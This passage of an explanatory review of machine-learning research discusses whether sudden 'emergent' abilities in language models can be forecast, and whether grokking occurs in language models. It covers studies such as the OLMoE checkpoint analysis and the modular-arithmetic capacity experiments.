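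A forecast based only on models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs came within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs barely improved it. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

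This is good evidence that some apparently unpredictable jumps are predictable with better measurements. But the forecasts were for models that already existed, and the method needs either worked solutions or a stronger model. The main comparisons also leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so they provide little evidence about whether the method can distinguish an ability that is about to appear from one that is not. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is when an ability appears within one training run.

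### Whether it matters in use

A jump in performance that depends on the metric can still be important if the metric matches what people need. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues this in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. As an athlete trains, the height they can jump increases steadily, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Measuring only the height would show no sudden change, even though the athlete can now clear a hurdle they could not clear before.

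Barak argues that many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they require many steps to all be right. The effect is much stronger for long tasks than for five-token sums. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it will complete 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues use the p^L formula to explain jumps away, but for these tasks it is a reason to expect them. A model that can notice and fix its own mistakes would do better than these figures suggest.

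Barak adds that people often don't know how to divide a difficult task into simpler steps until they have solved it. Developers might therefore predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do. Hints partly solve this problem, but only for questions whose solutions are already known.

The right metric depends on the use. One wrong digit makes an invoice wrong, but a translation with one wrong word may still be usable. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies on whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds.

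Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, are a recent example of a jump that matters in practice. The best score was about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025. Epoch AI's post *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* from the technology outlet QbitAI.

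The improvement is enormous, but it does not show an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense. This chart would plot scores against dates, and the models on it differ in much more than scale. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and alignment. GPT-5 Pro could also search the web and run code during its test. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need scores from models of several sizes, trained the same way and given the same tools.

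The rise is not evidence of grokking either, because the scores do not come from a single training run.

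## Whether language models grok and whether the two phenomena are linked

### Why grokking is hard to observe in language models

Researchers can identify grokking only if a network goes through a period when it has fitted its training set but still fails on held-out examples. Power and colleagues found such a period because they trained their network on the same few thousand examples many times. Developers usually train a language model on each text only once or a few times. If every batch is new, the loss on the next batch already measures performance on unseen text, so training loss and held-out loss stay close together.

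Language models are also trained to predict the next token but tested on other tasks, such as solving equations or writing code. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tasks have no natural division into training and held-out examples. The training text may contain some benchmark questions word for word, close variants of others, and nothing similar to the rest. This makes it hard to know what a model had already memorized when its score jumps during training.

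### Sudden gains that are not grokking

One well-documented jump involves copying. If "Ada Quill" appears early in a text, a trained model predicts "Quill" when "Ada" appears again. This takes two attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. The first tags each token with the token before it. The second, called an induction head, finds a position tagged with the current token and copies the token at that position.

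*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study in which Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as its induction heads formed. Their measure of how much earlier text helps a model predict later text rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in units of loss.

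These models had not fitted their training text before the jump, so this was not grokking. A chart of finished models by number of layers would also show a jump, because one-layer models never make the change. The same skill can therefore appear suddenly both during training and as layers are added, without any grokking. Some researchers use the word anyway, as in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, a 2025 paper by Lv and colleagues. Muckatira and colleagues note that this paper does not reproduce the original comparison of training and held-out examples.

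In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found a more general connection between jumps during training and jumps across model sizes. They compared benchmark scores with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts general text. Berti and colleagues report that on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold. The threshold did not depend on model size, and it remained with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and those with lower loss have it.

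This definition covers both kinds of chart. If models of different sizes train on the same amount of text, their loss is roughly L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants. An ability with a loss threshold of η appears once N exceeds N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). In a single model followed through training, the ability appears when the loss falls below η.

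Grokking does not fit this rule, because the training loss is already very low while the network still fails on held-out examples. The rule seems to hold in some small experiments. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that larger models learned to recall and continue earlier sequences after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes did so at about the same loss. The rule cannot hold for every benchmark, given the irregular patterns that Lourie and colleagues found.

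Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether different models acquire skills in the same order, an idea they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They ran 91 simple tests on checkpoints of models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tests needed one operation, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained several, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

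The order was similar even between families trained on different data. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Chained tasks usually appeared no earlier than their parts, but in 22 of 76 cases a chained task appeared before at least one of its parts.

The agreement weakened considerably when Liu and colleagues set each threshold relative to the model's own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach a large share of its best score without being able to do the task. Their results show that the timing of new skills has a structure that is not visible in the overall loss. But Liu and colleagues did not check whether a model had already memorized examples of a skill, so the results are not evidence of grokking. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they use "emergence" for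 a change during training.

### The claim that language models do grok

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) makes the most direct claim that grokking occurs in a language model of practical size. Li, Fan and Zhou studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on roughly one pass through its data. OLMoE is a "mixture of experts" model, in which each layer contains many subnetworks and a router selects a few for each token.

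Li and colleagues took 10,000 samples of training text from each of four fields: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a sample as memorized once its loss stayed below a cutoff and within 0.05 of its final value. They chose the cutoffs so that 20–25% of samples qualified before the last checkpoint. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmarks from the same fields.

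Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a substantial amount of text. The researchers then grouped training samples by when the model memorized them and test questions by when it began to answer them reliably, and paired training and test groups with similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they present, the training loss levelled off before the test score rose, and the delay was longer for text that the model memorized later.

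Li and colleagues call this "local grokking". They state that global grokking, the original kind, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". In global grokking, a network fits most of its training data and later generalizes to most of the test data.

Even local grokking only loosely fits the original definition. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized when the model predicts it fairly well, even if the model has not fitted it. In a check on the chemistry samples, they tried loss cutoffs between 1.5 and 2.0. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token, whereas the network of Power and colleagues answered its training examples almost perfectly. The loss on a sample can also level off before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalization.

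The grouping also creates some of the sharpness. Each test group consists of questions that the model began to answer reliably at the same checkpoint, so the group's score has to rise there.

The routing results are harder to dismiss. After the loss on a group of samples had levelled off, the model kept sending those samples through increasingly similar sequences of experts. The routes of mathematics samples did not converge with those of code samples, so the change was not a general drift in the router. The change resembles the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues found before their network's jump. The similarity of routes also tracked benchmark accuracy, with correlations above 0.92 in absolute value. But each correlation was computed from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

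### The case against, and a test in 2026

Jeffares and van der Schaar write that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, citing Dziri and colleagues (2024). They discount the results with images and film reviews because those depended on inflated starting weights. They consider a result more "grokking-like" if the delay is long, the jump is abrupt, and training performance is nearly perfect rather than merely level. The OLMoE results do not meet the last condition.

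The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Li and colleagues did not find standard grokking either. Their results may be closer to another pattern Jeffares and van der Schaar mention, in which a network keeps improving on unfamiliar kinds of data after its ordinary held-out performance has levelled off. However, Truong and colleagues found that a long delay can look like a failure to grok, so the failed attempts are not conclusive.

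Muckatira and colleagues criticize the OLMoE study for its extra round of training, which makes it unclear whether the gains came from pretraining alone. They also object that the study defines grokking by training loss, without a held-out set. Li and colleagues had repeated part of their analysis with a larger version of the extra training and found similar correlations, but this does not show what would happen without the extra training.

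Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They counted a pair as a training example if the key phrase from either sentence ("this sketch" or "this sketches") occurred in the training text, and as held out otherwise.

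In the main experiments, which used the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80% on the training pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the held-out pairs. This delay appeared for five grammatical patterns, but not when the same pairs were divided at random. A continuous measure of the models' preference for the grammatical sentence also generally rose over the same period, so the accuracy metric did not create the improvement.

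This is a cleaner comparison than the OLMoE study, but it shows a weaker effect than grokking. The models had not fitted the training pairs perfectly, and they may have learned the grammatical rule from other sentences. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and a random division does not control for that. The results also do not show how common the delay is. Only six of the 67 sets of sentence pairs met the researchers' requirements, such as accuracy that rose neither too early nor too late, and the researchers excluded one of the six from the main analysis because it showed no delay.

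### A theory that joins grokking and emergence

In Varma and colleagues' account, memorizing and general circuits compete. Huang, Hu and colleagues extended this account to networks of different sizes in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024). They trained one-layer transformers of various widths on addition modulo 113.

Two quantities moved in opposite directions as the networks grew. Larger networks could memorize more random answers. They also needed fewer training examples to generalize: a network of width 64 did so almost perfectly with 3,000 sums, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. In other words, the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues had described falls as networks grow. Together, the two quantities produce four training patterns:

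| Pattern | Size of the training set | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorize | Memorizes part of the set, then generalizes, so training and held-out accuracy rise together | Width 8, 3,000 sums |
| Ungrokking | Small enough to memorize, but below the critical size | Memorizes and does not generalize | Width 32, 2,600 sums |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | Memorizes, then partly generalizes | Width 32, 3,000 sums |
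| Grokking | Above the critical size, but still small enough to memorize | Memorizes, then generalizes much later | Width 64, 3,000 sums |

Progression can look like grokking on a chart of held-out accuracy, but it has a different cause. In progression, the network cannot memorize all its training data, so it can reduce its training loss further only by learning a rule. Its weight norm rises, whereas in grokking the norm falls as the more efficient circuit takes over. If any of these patterns applies to ordinary language-model training, it is most likely progression, because the training text usually far exceeds what the model can memorize.

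The framework also explains double descent, in which performance improves with size, gets worse and then improves again. When trained on 2,600 sums, small networks generalized to some extent, those with widths from 24 to 40 did not, and larger ones began to generalize again. When trained on 4,000 or more, networks improved steadily as width increased. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would make the dip more pronounced, and confirmed this with (a + b)² modulo 113.

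To extend the theory to emergent abilities, they mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples whose answers were random and so had to be memorized. Networks trained on this mixture scored near zero on held-out addition problems until they were about 1,570 times larger than a network that could learn addition when trained only on addition. This made addition an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues' definition.

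Huang and colleagues suggest that memorization uses up a small network's capacity, while a large network has enough left over to develop the general circuit. They compare this to pretraining, where a language model must store many facts while learning general skills. They also found that the ability appeared in smaller networks when each task had its own parameters, which supports their explanation. However, the amount of random data made little difference to the size required. If spare capacity were the whole explanation, doubling the amount to memorize should have required a noticeably larger network, unless the sizes tested were too far apart to reveal the change.

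The experiment shows that competition between memorization and generalization can produce a jump across model sizes. It does not show that emergent abilities are a form of grokking, because the jump is in accuracy between networks of different sizes, while grokking occurs during the training of a single network. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only algorithmic tasks. In the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues, limited capacity had the reverse effect, and small models learned the general text but did not memorize the facts.

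### How model size affects grokking

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, looked for the model size at which the delay begins. They trained two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 on half of the division table for various prime numbers, with ten runs for each combination.

Networks that seem large enough to memorize their training set do not always grok. Song and Ye estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The training set for division modulo 113 has 6,328 entries of about 6.8 bits each, so a network would need roughly 55,000 parameters to memorize it. Some networks above this estimated size generalized without a delay.

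Song and Ye therefore compared how long each network took to memorize the same number of random answers with how long it took to generalize on real division. Small networks generalized faster than they could memorize, so there was no delay. As networks grew, both processes became faster, but memorization sped up more. By one of their fitted formulas, doubling the size of a network that was using half its capacity would make it memorize about 16 times faster but generalize only about twice as fast.

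The size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which all ten runs showed a delay. Across ten primes, the rank correlation between the two sizes was 0.988, but the predicted sizes were typically about 48% too large. This error varied with the training settings, and the tests of network depth and starting weights were inconclusive.

The formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168, which have larger tables, no network size would grok in every run. This was only roughly right, as Song and Ye found sizes that consistently grokked for the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none for 193, 197 or 199.

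These results partly confirm Elton's suspicion that larger models grok more readily, but they don't make grokking an emergent ability. Many of the smaller networks also learned to divide, and they did so without the delay between memorization and generalization that appeared in larger ones.

### From small networks to large language models

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer, similar in design to GPT-2, on arithmetic modulo 97. It memorized the training set and generalized later. Once it had generalized, they could bypass layers 16 to 31 with almost no effect on accuracy. They present the experiment as evidence that grokking extends to large language models. But the network learned from sums rather than language, so the experiment shows only that a network this deep can grok.

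Other work links the two phenomena by analogy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, describe emergent abilities as "analogous phase-transition phenomena" and apply the mathematics of physical phase transitions to grokking. They tested this approach on a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 97. Two methods of estimating the numbers that describe the transition agreed to within 10%, which supports their description of grokking in that network. They did not test whether the same description fits a language model's abilities as its size increases.

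*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking could become useful as developers run out of high-quality text. They could train a model on the same text for much longer, hoping that it eventually generalizes better. This repetition would make training more like the original grokking experiments. But the model would still have to fit an enormous training set first, and in small networks plentiful data tends to remove the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. The idea that long repetition would make a large language model grok is still a guess.
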